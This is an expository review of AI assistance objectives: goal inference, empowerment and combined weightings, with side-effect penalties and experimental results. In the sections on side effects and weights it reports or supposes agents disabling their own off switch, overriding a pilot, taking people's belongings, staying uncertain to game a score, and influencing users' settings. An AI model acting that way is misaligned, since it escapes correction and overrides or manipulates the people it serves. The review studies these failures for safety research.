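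*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies repeated games in which both the person and the assistant learn, and measures how well they do together. By contrast, *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* fixes a model of the user in advance and finds the best assistance for that model. If the model overestimates how clearly people express themselves, the assistant will ask too few questions.

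## How do combined objectives weigh the goal against the options?

A combined objective includes an estimate of what the person wants and a measure of what they could still do if that estimate is wrong. Sometimes one action serves the goal better and another leaves more options open, so designers need a rule for choosing between them. In most designs, the rule depends on a number someone has to set.

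### Adding options to the reward

The simplest rule is a weighted sum. Du and colleagues train their assistant on

R(s) = R_original(s) + c × 𝓔(s),

where 𝓔(s) is the person's empowerment in state s and c is a weight of zero or more. R_original covers things that matter whatever the goal is, such as avoiding collisions, so the general formula doesn't estimate a goal at all. Their version for Lunar Lander comes closer to a true combination. A copilot program shares the controls with a human pilot and earns reward for landing at the right site. It can't observe where the site is, so it has to look for clues in the pilot's last 20 inputs.

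The weight c sets how much reward the copilot should give up for more empowerment. Du and colleagues tried values from 0.00001 to 10 with simulated pilots and got the best results at 0.001. A higher c makes the copilot concentrate on keeping the craft steady, and if c is too high, the copilot overrides the pilot and hovers. The value 0.001 is of little use outside this game, because the copilot measured empowerment as the spread of the craft's simulated end positions.

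Du and colleagues also suggest a hybrid that switches between the two objectives. If an assistant in their grid simulation had blocked the goal square and left the person waiting, switching to empowerment would make it move the block. But someone has to decide what triggers the switch, and a person who stands still may be stuck or just resting. Outside a grid of movable blocks, the assistant may also have done something it can't undo before it switches.

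### Penalising lost options

Other designs start with a reward function and discourage side effects. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) treats writing a reward function as a repeated game. The designers supply a reward function, the agent acts on it, and the designers correct the mistakes they notice. A correction does little good if the agent has already broken a machine it needs, so the agent should avoid actions that would prevent it from doing well under a corrected reward.

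Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a list of auxiliary reward functions. For each one, the agent learns Qᵢ(s, a), the most reward it could collect under that function after taking action a. It then maximises

R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅),

where ∅ means doing nothing. Suppose that after doing nothing, the agent could collect 5, 3 and 2 points under three auxiliary functions, and that pushing a crate into a corner would cut the 5 to 1. The fraction is then 4/10. At the paper's default λ of 0.67, the push costs about 0.27 points, so the agent will take a longer route if that costs less.

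The auxiliary functions don't have to resemble what anyone wants, and Turner and colleagues generate them at random. They reason that an agent able to achieve one goal tends to be able to achieve others, so an agent that protects its options for arbitrary goals will often protect them for the right one.

They loosely interpret λ as the designer's belief about how wrong the reward function might be. In their experiments, reaching the goal ends the episode, so the agent can no longer achieve anything under the auxiliary functions. The fraction is then 1, and a goal worth 1 point brings a net reward of 1 − λ. If λ is above 1, the agent does better by never finishing. They suggest that designers can start with a high λ and lower it until the agent behaves usefully, which is safer than starting with λ too low.

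Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, instead add a reward for being able to do other tasks later:

r_aux(s) = b × D(s) × Σ F(i) Vᵢ(s).

Here b is the weight on future tasks, and F(i) is the probability of future task i. Each future task is to reach a particular state, and all states are assumed to be equally likely goals. Vᵢ(s) is γⁿ if the agent needs n steps to reach the goal, so at γ = 0.9 it is 0.73 for a goal three steps away, and it is 0 for a goal the agent has made unreachable. D(s) is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that.

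Krakovna and colleagues choose the highest b that still lets the agent complete its current task. Testing for this value is less arbitrary than guessing it, but the test uses the task as the designers specified it. If they tell the corridor robot to clear A when the person wants B, the test ensures only that the robot still clears A.

Rewarding future options can also make an agent interfere with people. If someone is about to eat a plate of sushi, every future task that involves the sushi will become impossible, so the agent has a reason to take the plate away. Krakovna and colleagues prevent this by comparing the agent's position with a baseline, the state that would have come about by default. In predictable environments, the agent's credit for each future task is the smaller of γⁿ and γᵐ, where the task would take n steps from the agent's position and m steps from the baseline. The agent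 gets no credit for saving the sushi, because it would have been eaten by default.

The choice of baseline also causes problems. Suppose a robot earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. If it compares the world with one in which it never acted, the intact vase counts as a continuing side effect, so the robot may collect its reward and put the vase back on the belt. Turner and colleagues therefore compare each action with doing nothing at that moment. Krakovna and colleagues object that this misses delayed effects, such as when an agent opens a door to leave the house and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent shuts it. Once the door is open, the vase would break if the agent did nothing, so the agent has no reason to go back. Krakovna and colleagues instead compare with inaction from the start, which gives the agent a reason to shut the door.

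Both methods protect existing options but don't reward the agent for adding new ones. Under Krakovna and colleagues' baseline, the agent gets no credit for opening a door that would otherwise have stayed shut. Turner and colleagues penalise gains in ability as well as losses, because an agent that is about to be shut down could gain a lot of ability by disabling its off switch. Neither method would give the corridor robot a reason to clear B in case the person wanted it.

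As Heitzig and Potham point out, both methods also measure options from the agent's perspective. If the robot in the corridor drops A's crate in front of B, it loses almost nothing, because it can easily lift the crate again. The person can't lift it, so they lose access to B.

A penalty for reducing the person's empowerment would address that problem but not others. Krakovna and colleagues note that empowerment can stay the same when one reachable state replaces another. If the robot moves the only crate from B to A, the person can still reach exactly one room, so their empowerment hasn't changed, even if they needed A and can no longer reach it.

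### Choosing among actions that are good enough

Designers can also let the person's own action stand unless it is much worse than the best one. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, developed this rule for a copilot that knows how to fly but not where the pilot wants to go. The copilot chooses the action a that maximises

f(a, a_H), subject to Q′(a) ≥ (1 − α) Q′(a*).

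Here a_H is the pilot's input, f measures how similar two actions are, and a* is the action the copilot estimates to be best. Q′ is the value of an action minus the value of the worst one available. α sets how much loss the copilot tolerates. When α is 0, the copilot allows only the best action, and when α is 1, it always follows the pilot's input.

Suppose the pilot in Lunar Lander steers left with the main engine off. The copilot assigns this action a value of 5, compared with 8 for steering left with the engine on and 10 for the best action, steering right with the engine on. If α is 0.6, any action worth at least 4 is acceptable, so the copilot follows the pilot. If α is 0.4, the minimum is 6, so the copilot turns on the engine but still steers left. If α is 0, the minimum is 10, so the copilot steers right with the engine on.

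Besides respecting the pilot's choices, this rule has a practical advantage. Pilots steer by seeing what their inputs do and adjusting them, so if the copilot keeps ignoring those inputs, later ones become less informative.

The best α depends on the pilot. It was 0 for a simulated pilot that only signalled the direction of the landing site, and about 0.5 for pilots that reacted slowly or sometimes pressed the wrong key. Reddy and colleagues chose 0.6 for real people by judgement, to suit the difficulty of the game and an average player. They also set α to 0 whenever the person pressed nothing.

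Brown mentions a related design that replaces similarity with empowerment. The assistant works out which policies are good enough for the inferred goal, then picks the most empowering of them:

maximise 𝓔(π), subject to V(π) ≥ (1 − α) V*.

V(π) is the expected reward of policy π, and V* is the highest expected reward available. This rule guarantees that the assistant gives up no more than a fraction α of the reward it estimates it could get. If that estimate is wrong, the guarantee may not hold for the actual reward. For example, a copilot that is confident about the wrong landing site may reject the pilot's correct input because it underestimates the reward.

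### Letting behaviour set the balance

Effective empowerment, from *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, mixes the two approaches without an explicit weight. It depends on what a person usually does, so their habits largely take the place of a goal estimate. This avoids an arbitrary weight but can reinforce habits. If someone has never used B, their behaviour gives the assistant no reason to keep it open, even if they avoided it only because a crate was in the way.

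Heitzig and Potham's design doesn't allow an objective to combine a person's inferred goal with their range of options. Under their neutrality condition, a person's power may depend only on how many goals they can achieve and how well, so swapping their chances of achieving a likely goal and an unlikely one leaves their power unchanged. Their working hypothesis is that an assistant can be safe and useful without estimating anyone's actual goal, which would make a combined objective unnecessary.

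### What is one bit worth?

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that clearing only door A is worth 1 if the person wants A and 0 if they want B. Clearing both doors takes longer, so it is worth 0.8 in either case, but it leaves the person with 1 bit of choice. Each bit adds w to the robot's score.

If the robot assigns probability p to the person wanting A, clearing only A scores p and clearing both scores 0.8 + w. It therefore clears only A when p is above 0.8 + w. With w at 0.1, it needs to be more than 90% sure. With w at 0.2, it never clears only A, even if it is certain.

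The good-enough rule leads to a similar choice. With α = 0.1, clearing both is acceptable as long as 0.8 is at least 90% of the best expected reward, so the robot commits when p is above about 0.89. With α = 0.2, it never commits.

A designer could use Krakovna and colleagues' tuning method to choose the highest w at which the robot still commits when it is certain, which is just below 0.2. But that number depends on how long the second door takes to clear. In a corridor where clearing both doors was worth 0.95, the robot would never commit at a weight of 0.05 or more, so a weight tuned in the first corridor would make it waste time every morning in this one.

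A fixed weight sets in advance how sure the robot must be before it reduces the person's options. The robot may then be too cautious with someone whose wishes are obvious and too careless with someone whose wishes are hard to infer.

### A weight that follows confidence

Brown suggests that the weight w might change with the assistant's confidence in the inferred goal, but doesn't give a formula. For example, w could be 0.3 times the entropy of the robot's beliefs, which is 1 bit when A and B are equally likely and 0 when the robot is certain.

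This fixes the problem of a robot that never commits. When the robot is certain, w is 0, so it clears only A. It starts to commit when p is above about 0.92. If p is 0.65, the entropy is 0.93 bits and w is 0.28, so it clears both doors.

But the robot may have the wrong p. It inferred a probability of 0.95 for A from three steps by a distracted person, when the right figure was 0.65. At 0.95, the entropy is 0.29 bits and w is 0.086, so the robot commits to A. The person gets 0.65 on average, although clearing both doors would have given them 0.8. A fixed weight of 0.1 would have led to the same mistake. Preventing it would take a weight of at least 0.15. The robot would then also clear both doors when 0.95 was correct, losing 0.15 of expected value each time.

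An adaptive weight therefore relies on the same confidence that the options were supposed to protect against. In this example, it also gives the same scores as adding 0.3 times effective empowerment if the person's habits match the robot's beliefs, so changing the measure of choice doesn't necessarily remove the problem.

The adaptive weight can also reward the robot for staying uncertain. Suppose the robot starts with p at 0.5 and could find out for certain, with no effort or delay, which room the person wants. If it doesn't find out, w is 0.3 and clearing both doors scores 1.1. If it does, w falls to 0 and the best possible score is 1. A robot that maximised this score would avoid the information, and the person would get 0.8 instead of 1.

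With a fixed weight, free information never lowers the robot's expected score, because the value of a bit doesn't depend on what the robot believes. Designers could try to keep this property when the weight varies by having the robot plan as if the current weight were fixed. But a robot that learned by trial and error from the total score could still discover that it scores higher by staying uncertain.

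Brown objects that a simple tuning parameter is either hackable or arbitrarily locked in. This example supports both parts of the objection, but it doesn't show that every combined objective must fail. A parameter that designers chose by testing isn't entirely arbitrary, and a fixed parameter is locked in only if nobody can change it later. An adaptive weight is easiest to hack when it depends on something the assistant can influence, such as its own uncertainty.

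### When the rewards are on the wrong scale

A weighted sum can also turn a harmless error in goal inference into a harmful one. If the robot assumes that β is 1 when it is really 0.2, it may infer rewards that are all a fifth of their true size. This does no harm on its own, but the measure of choice doesn't shrink with the rewards, so each bit of choice counts five times as much relative to them.

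The table shows how sure the robot must be of A before it clears only that door, using the same illustrative corridor.

| Rule | Rewards on the right scale | Rewards five times too small | Rewards five times too large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight, w = 0.1 | 0.90 | Never commits | 0.82 |
| Fixed weight, w = 0.2 | Never commits | Never commits | 0.84 |
| Weight of 0.3 times the entropy | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
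| Good-enough rule, α = 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

The good-enough rule does best when the reward is rescaled because it compares rewards only with other rewards. Reddy and colleagues chose the form of their rule partly for this reason. In Turner and colleagues' method, the designer must multiply λ by the same factor as the main reward to keep the agent's behaviour the same. That is easy if the designer rescaled the reward on purpose, but not if an unnoticed error in the model of the person caused the rescaling.

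The good-enough rule still depends on the robot's beliefs about which goal is right. If the robot mistakenly assigns a probability of 0.95 to one goal, the rule allows only A, as does the adaptive weight.

### Can a better estimate of confidence help?

Designers could add a "none of these" candidate to the goal set, so that the robot can assign some probability to the person's goal not being on the list. They then have to specify how someone with an unlisted goal would behave. Suppose they model such a person as stepping left or right at random, and set the starting probabilities to 0.1 for "none of these" and 0.45 each for A and B.

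If the person takes three steps towards A on the way to the fuse box, the probability of "none of these" falls from 0.1 to 0.06 and the probability of A rises to 0.89, because the steps are less likely under random movement than under the goal of reaching A. Like estimating β, adding the extra candidate helps if the person wanders back and forth, but not if they walk straight to something that isn't on the list.

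Including "none of these" is also of little use unless the robot has something sensible to do when it applies. Suppose the robot can ask the person what they want, which leads to help worth 0.85 whatever the answer. If we ignore the value of extra options, the robot would ask after those three steps only if "none of these" had started with a probability above about 0.17. The designers now have to choose this starting probability instead of a weight on bits, but its meaning is clearer because they can estimate how often people want something that isn't on the list.

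Checking the robot's confidence against experience would correct more kinds of error. Suppose the robot gave one room a probability of 0.95 on 100 mornings, and the person wanted that room on only 78 of them. The robot should then treat its 0.95 as 0.78, which is low enough that clearing both doors is better even if w is 0. This correction works whether the mistakes came from a wrong β or a missing goal, as long as future mornings resemble past ones.

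It is hard to find out which room the person wanted. If the robot clears only door A and the person settles for it, the robot's guess will look correct in a record of which room they entered. The designers would need to ask people what they wanted, or sometimes clear both doors and see where they go.

The weight could also depend on results instead of confidence. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) increases the weight on caution after observed losses and reduces it after safe actions, aiming for a loss rate that the user sets. A corridor robot using this method would become more cautious each time someone complained about a blocked door, even if it remained confident in wrong estimates. The method is promising for frequent, minor mistakes that people notice. It is much less suitable for preventing value lock-in, because a low long-run average loss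 doesn't help if a single mistake is permanent, and people whose preferences the assistant has changed may not report a loss.

Alternatively, the person could set the balance. Reddy and colleagues present α as a control that lets users adjust how much help they get. A pilot who finds the copilot too intrusive could raise α, and one who keeps crashing could lower it. This avoids relying on the designers' judgement or the assistant's estimate, provided that the assistant can't change α or gain by influencing the person's choice. For example, an assistant whose score rose with α would have a reason to make the person feel more capable than they are.

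## How have these objectives performed in experiments?

Du and colleagues' 2020 grid simulation is the most direct comparison of goal inference and choice maximisation. Later studies used larger simulated worlds and, in a few cases, real people, but several compared a new method only with weak alternatives.

### A person boxed in by blocks

The assistant in this simulation can move blocks that the person can't, but it doesn't know which square the person wants to reach. Du and colleagues put the person in a corner, trapped by two blocks, or in the centre of the grid, with a block on each side. They ran 100 trials with random goals and counted a trial as a failure if the person didn't reach the goal within 1,000 steps.

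Some goal-inferring assistants had a list of two possible goals, which either included the true goal or left it out. Another assistant treated every square as a possible goal. The table gives the share of trials in which the person reached the goal and the average number of steps in those trials.

| Assistant | Person in the corner | Person in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two goals including the true one | 100%, 4.35 steps | 100%, 2.57 steps |
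| Goal inference, two goals without the true one | 92%, 4.51 steps | 55%, 3.30 steps |
| Goal inference, every square a possible goal | 90%, 4.35 steps | 50%, 2.27 steps |
| Empowerment | 100%, 5.24 steps | 100%, 4.80 steps |
| Approximate empowerment | 99%, 8.79 steps | 100%, 6.71 steps |
| Assistant that knows the goal | 100%, 4.10 steps | 100%, 1.91 steps |

The failures happened when the assistant put a block on the goal. The person then waited beside the block, so the assistant learned nothing more and left it there until the trial ended.

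The assistant that considered every square always had the true goal on its list, so a missing goal can't explain its 50% success rate. The person has a block on every side and can't walk anywhere until the assistant moves one, so the assistant probably has very little evidence about the goal when it makes its first move. An assistant with only two candidate goals can more easily avoid putting a block on either.

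This failure comes partly from how the assistant interpreted the person's behaviour. Someone who wanted a free square would have walked to it, so standing next to a block suggests that the goal is underneath. An assistant with every square on its list of possible goals could have inferred this and moved the block again. If the true goal wasn't on the list, the assistant couldn't have identified it, however long the person waited.

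Empowerment avoided the problem because a block next to the person reduces the number of places they can go, whatever their goal is. However, it was slower. When the list was short and correct, both approaches succeeded in every trial in the centre, but the person needed 4.80 steps with empowerment and 2.57 with goal inference. The other step counts are a less fair comparison because they exclude failed trials.

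Whether the extra steps are worthwhile depends on how often the list omits the true goal and how bad a failure is. If a failed trial counts as 1,000 steps, goal inference loses its advantage in the centre once the true goal is missing in about one trial in 200. If a failed trial counts as only 10 steps, goal inference remains faster on average until the true goal is missing in about 60% of trials.

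With 100 trials, chance could easily explain the difference between 50% and 55%, but not the difference between 55% and 100%. Du and colleagues also highlighted arrangements where the person was trapped, because help matters most there. The results don't show how often goal inference fails when the person can already move freely.

### Landing with a copilot

Du and colleagues tested their combined objective in Lunar Lander, where the copilot can't see the landing site. They trained some copilots on the game's reward alone and others on that reward plus an empowerment term. The table shows how often each of four flawed simulated pilots landed with the best copilot of each kind, averaged over 10 runs of 100 games.

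| Simulated pilot | No copilot | Copilot without empowerment | Copilot with empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0% | 5.9% | 9.7% |
| Repeats its last input 85% of the time | 11.9% | 38.4% | 37.3% |
| Gives a wrong input 30% of the time | 11.6% | 8.5% | 30.7% |
| Steers only left or right | 0% | 2.8% | 10.8% |

The empowerment term helped most when the pilot gave wrong inputs. That pilot did slightly worse with the ordinary copilot than alone, perhaps because wrong inputs are poor evidence about the landing site. For the pilot that repeated its inputs, the empowerment term made almost no difference. None of these teams did as well as the unimpaired pilot, which landed 58.2% of the time without help.

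Twenty people aged 21 to 49 then played 50 games with each kind of copilot. The researchers varied the order and didn't tell the players how the copilots differed. Each copilot had trained for 500 games with the simulated pilot that repeated its inputs, and it kept learning while the person played. The players landed in 33% of games with the empowerment term and 17% without it, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001).

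The players also rated both copilots on a seven-point scale. They agreed more strongly that the copilot with empowerment made parts of the task easier (6.4 against 5.55). They also gave it a higher average score for letting them control the craft (4.7 against 3.6), but this difference was not significant after correcting for the number of questions. Their comments suggest that it steadied the craft but took away some of their control over sideways movement, although the method is meant to give people more control.

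Both copilots earned reward for landing at the right site, so the study supports adding an empowerment term to a task reward, but it doesn't show that empowerment could replace the task reward. Part of the benefit may have come from faster learning. Du and colleagues expected the extra term to speed up learning, and the copilots had little training, so the copilot without the term might have caught up with more practice.

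The benefit depended on the weight, because too high a weight made the copilot hover instead of landing. Du and colleagues used 0.001, the best of the values they tried. The main text doesn't give landing rates for the other weights, so it is hard to tell how precise the choice has to be. The weight they chose with simulated pilots also worked for real players, which is encouraging, although the game was the same.

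### More blocks and a shared kitchen

In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers and colleagues tested assistants on the original block-moving task, which has two blocks, and on harder versions with five, seven and ten. With two blocks, their method for maximising effective empowerment learned more slowly than Du and colleagues' method but eventually earned about as much reward. With more blocks, it earned considerably more, while Du and colleagues' method did worse than an assistant that acted at random. Assistants that inferred a goal or a whole reward function also failed on all but the easiest version.

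Myers and colleagues then used Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare dishes together. The simulated human was a program trained to imitate recorded play. The table gives the average reward in three kitchens, labelled with the researchers' names.

| Assistant | Asymmetric Advantages | Coordination Ring | Cramped Room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective empowerment | 72.00 | 8.40 | 91.33 |
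| Reward inference | 60.33 | 5.96 | 39.24 |
| Du and colleagues' method | 36.71 | 5.69 | 5.13 |
| Random actions | 59.36 | 6.02 | 69.26 |

The assistant that maximised effective empowerment beat random actions by 21%, 40% and 32%. These gains are much smaller than its leads over the weakest alternatives. In Cramped Room, it scored almost 18 times as much as Du and colleagues' method, mainly because that method did so badly.

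Myers and colleagues describe the older method as no better than random. That is fair for Coordination Ring, where the difference is within the margin of error, but in the other two kitchens the older method was clearly worse than random. Both methods are forms of choice maximisation and are supposed to increase a person's influence over what happens. The older one uses a crude approximation that helped people land a spacecraft but made a cook less productive than random help did.

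Reward inference was about as good as random actions in two kitchens and 43% worse in Cramped Room. The assistant used only one method of recovering a reward function from behaviour, and a competent helper should beat random actions, so these results don't show that goal inference can't work in such settings. AssistanceZero, for example, helped people build houses when there were more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

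The experiments show that an assistant can help with a goal it never estimates. In Coordination Ring, the assistant learned to wait for the human to put an onion in a pot and then add another onion to the same pot, even though a second pot was nearly full. An assistant optimising only for finishing a dish quickly might have filled the second pot instead. Planning ahead also mattered in the block-moving task, where an assistant that chose the most empowering action at each step, without considering later steps, did far worse than the standard version.

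However, the scores measure success at the task, not how many different things the human could have done, so an assistant could score highly in a kitchen while making it harder to cook anything else. Myers and colleagues ran no tests with real people, who may behave differently from a program that imitates them.

### Completing code

In 2025, Ellis and colleagues tested Empower, their method for training a programming assistant to stop where the programmer has a real decision to make. They trained the assistant on another language model's solutions to 4,138 programming problems, so the method needed no human ratings.

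Ellis and colleagues first tested Empower with simulated programmers on 554 competition problems. At each turn, the assistant suggested some code, and a larger language model playing the programmer accepted or rejected it and then added a little of its own. They combined three assistant models with two simulated programmers, and compared Empower with untrained versions of each assistant and with versions trained to continue for a fixed or random length.

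Empower solved the most problems in all six combinations. The abstract gives an average improvement of 192% over a baseline trained to write the next 20 pieces of text, but the detailed results support that figure for only one combination, where the success rate rose from 9.7% to 28.2%. Across all six, the improvements over that baseline range from 31% to 191% and average 107%. Improvements over the best alternative in each combination range from 10% to 151%. The smallest improvement, from a success rate of 19.8% to 21.8%, could be due to chance.

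The programmer's acceptance of suggestions was a poor guide to success. With one of the two simulated programmers, untrained assistants that wrote very short suggestions had the highest acceptance rates for all three models, but they solved fewer problems than Empower. Ellis and colleagues therefore added a score that also takes the programmer's effort into account. A correct program earns

0.999^(0.1 × pieces read + 0.5 × pieces written),

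and an incorrect one earns 0. If the programmer reads 1,000 pieces of suggested text and writes 200, a correct program earns 0.82. Empower had the highest average on this score in all six combinations too.

The experiments compare ways of deciding how much code to suggest, and Empower's stopping rule was better than a fixed length. They do not compare choice maximisation with goal inference, because none of the alternatives to Empower learned a reward function or kept a list of possible goals. The standard prompt even told the assistants to try to infer what the programmer wanted next.

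Eighteen people then tried Empower and an untrained assistant that suggested up to 20 pieces of text. Each person worked on one of two Python problems, first alone for 25 minutes and then for up to 15 minutes with each assistant. The order was random, and neither the participants nor the researchers knew which assistant was which. Fourteen (78%) said they would enjoy using Empower more. The paper gives a p-value of 0.015, which matches a one-sided test. A two-sided test, which also allows for a preference for the other assistant, gives 0.031.

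Participants accepted 8.1% of Empower's suggestions and 6.2% of the untrained assistant's. They also deleted fewer characters per accepted suggestion with Empower, 9.6 compared with 12.9. But Empower made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person compared with 333, so people accepted roughly 17 from Empower and 21 from the untrained assistant. Participants may have liked Empower because it gave them much less to read, about 9,000 characters in total compared with 27,000.

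Only 61% of participants found Empower's suggestions more relevant, which could easily be due to chance. Ellis and colleagues reported preferences, acceptances and deletions, but not whether participants solved the problem faster or more often. They used a much looser threshold for people than for the simulated programmers (4 instead of 0.32) because participants in a small preliminary study tended to prefer it. The two sets of results therefore concern rather different versions of the assistant.

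### Penalising side effects

Attainable utility preservation, which penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue other goals, has done well in small gridworlds. Turner and colleagues tested it in five, each designed to test for a particular mistake: permanently pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling the agent's own off switch, rescuing a vase and then putting it back in danger, or stopping a pallet on its way to a person.

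The full version avoided all five mistakes. An agent with no penalty made the first three. Under an earlier method, which penalises an agent only for making states harder to reach, the agent disabled its off switch and put the vase back. The standard setting used 30 random auxiliary goals, but five were enough.

A simpler version of attainable utility preservation, which learned by trial and error without a model of the world, also disabled the switch. In this grid, the switch ends the run after two steps unless the agent disables it. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, which earns 1 point per step, and γ is 0.996. Disabling the switch now is worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250 points. Doing nothing is worth 249, because the agent can still disable the switch at the next step. This version therefore measures a change of only 1 point.

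The full version uses its model to predict that if it kept doing nothing, it would be switched off and earn almost nothing more. Disabling the switch therefore changes its prospects by nearly 250 points and brings a large penalty. This is a good result for keeping an AI correctable, but the agent had a perfect model of a tiny world. An agent with a worse model might fail to predict the shutdown.

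In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) used a much larger world called SafeLife, based on Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules make patterns of cells grow, die or stay the same. The agent earns reward for creating or removing certain cells. It should also leave green cells alone, but disturbing them doesn't change its reward. The researchers used a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network generated from random exploration, and compared the resulting agent with one trained by the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

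| Task | Reward compared with no penalty | Side effects compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | Higher | 28% |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |
| Build patterns, more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build patterns while new cells keep appearing | 111% | 39% |

The attainable utility preservation penalty reduced side effects in every task, sometimes without any loss of reward. In some of the tasks where little changed on its own, agents penalised for changing anything caused even less damage, but they earned less reward. When new cells kept appearing, they usually earned nothing. Attainable utility preservation was more useful there because it didn't treat every change as equally bad.

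Attainable utility preservation was sensitive to its settings, however. The agent became more cautious when the penalty weight was raised from its default of 0.1 to 0.5, and it stopped moving at higher weights. Adding auxiliary goals had helped in the small grids, but in SafeLife, using four or eight of them made side effects worse. Turner and colleagues could not fully explain why.

The main comparison tested the agents in the same eight environments they had trained in, so it did not measure how well they avoid damage in unfamiliar ones, which a designer would want to know. Side effects tended to increase with the number of environments, but even the worst version with the penalty caused less damage than the agent without it.

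These experiments come closest to testing a combined objective with a faulty reward, because the reward left out the green cells. But the rest of the reward was correct. Nobody gave the agent a reward for the wrong task and measured how well people could recover afterwards. The tests measured the agent's own options, so they don't show whether the method preserves a person's choices.

### Robot arms and unfamiliar tasks

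More evidence about goal inference with real people comes from experiments on shared autonomy, in which a person and a program control the same machine. Reddy and colleagues tested their program, a copilot, with 12 people playing a video game and four flying a real quadrotor, a small helicopter with four rotors. The copilot helped them without being given a list of their possible goals, but Reddy and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept.

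Standard goal inference is hard to beat when the robot's list of possible goals includes the right one. *Learning to Share Autonomy Across Repeated Interaction* (2021) compared a Bayesian assistant with one that learned from earlier demonstrations. People reached known goals about equally easily with either, and the difference in their effort was not significant. The study calls the Bayesian approach the gold standard for tasks the robot already knows.

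*Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021) tested what happens when the robot hasn't learned the task. Its method, CASA, adjusts the robot's help according to how confident the robot is that it recognises what the person is doing. Participants used a keyboard to steer a simulated seven-joint robot arm. One task had a goal on the robot's list, one had a goal missing from the list, and one required a skill the robot hadn't learned. Participants then gave five demonstrations of each unfamiliar task to teach it to the robot, and tried the task again.

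*SARI* (2022), a later study of a competing method, found a weakness in this kind of confidence. Ten people steered a robot through some tasks it had seen before and some it hadn't. On the unfamiliar tasks, CASA increased the total time because, according to the study, the robot mistook the new task for one it knew. The corridor robot made the same mistake with the fuse box. The sample was small and the researchers had their own method to promote, but the result is evidence that the problem also occurs with real users.

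None of these studies gave the robot a reason to keep the person's other options open. Repeating the unfamiliar tasks with an empowerment term would be useful, since supporters of empowerment expect it to help most when the robot has misunderstood the goal.

### Where the tests are missing

The table covers the conditions that matter most for reward hacking and lock-in. "None" means that no experiment described so far tested that combination, though other experiments may have.

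| Condition | Goal inference | Choice maximisation | Combined objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal missing from the list | Du and colleagues: success falls to 55% in the centre; *SARI*: help slows people down | Du and colleagues: 100% success, with no list to get wrong | None for a missing goal; Turner and colleagues left green cells out of the reward |
| Wrong weight on options | No weight to set | No weight to set | Du and colleagues: copilot hovers; Turner and colleagues: agent stops moving |
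| Increasingly strong optimisation | Learned rewards: true score rises, then collapses | None | None |
| Changing preferences | Williams and colleagues: simulated users, one or two turns | None | None |
| Several people | Yang and colleagues: bystanders lose choices | Yang and colleagues: bystanders lose choices | None |
| Real users | Reddy and colleagues: 16 people; *SARI*: 10 people | Ellis and colleagues: 18 people | Du and colleagues: 20 people |
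| Long-run lock-in | None | None | None |

The column for combined objectives has the most gaps. Researchers have shown that a badly chosen weight can make an assistant useless, but they haven't shown what happens when the weight is reasonable and the estimated goal is wrong. Du and colleagues' grid trials would be a good way to test this, because they already include wrong goal lists and measure both success and speed. Researchers could run an assistant with a combined objective through the same trials at several weights.

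The lack of tests under strong optimisation is just as important, because a short test can miss the kind of collapse that researchers saw with learned rewards. None of these studies increased the optimisation of a choice measure step by step to look for this. Ellis and colleagues' assistant would reveal little about it, because the assistant learned to imitate selected pieces of existing code in a single pass through the data and so had little opportunity to find unusual ways of raising a score.

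Tests with several people are also recent. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) notes that earlier work on assistants that don't estimate goals either considered one assistant and one user or assumed that the user and the bystanders were opponents.

Every column includes real users, but they spent little time with the assistants. Participants played 50 games with each copilot in Du and colleagues' study and had 15 minutes with each programming assistant in Ellis and colleagues' study. Neither study asked people to change their goals partway through.

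*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests a broader idea of choice by scoring how well AI assistants support the agency of simulated users. In one set of tests, a student asks for guidance on a coursework question but doesn't want to be told the answer. The assistant scores well if it gives useful background and leaves the student to work out the answer. Because the benchmark compares finished assistants, it can't show which training objective made one better than another. Researchers could, however, use it to compare versions of the same model trained on different objectives.

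Long-run lock-in is the largest gap in the experimental evidence. The off-switch grid tested whether an agent would let someone stop it, which is necessary for avoiding lock-in, but the test lasted only a few steps. Qiu and colleagues studied a longer feedback loop between people and language models, but didn't compare goal inference, choice maximisation and combinations of the two.

A simple simulation could start to fill this gap. The simulated person would have one goal for the first hundred trials and another for the next hundred, and the researchers would measure how long each assistant took to adapt and whether its earlier actions had made the new goal unreachable. A study of real preferences would need to follow people for months. It would also need a group without the assistant, because people also change their minds or settle into habits on their own.
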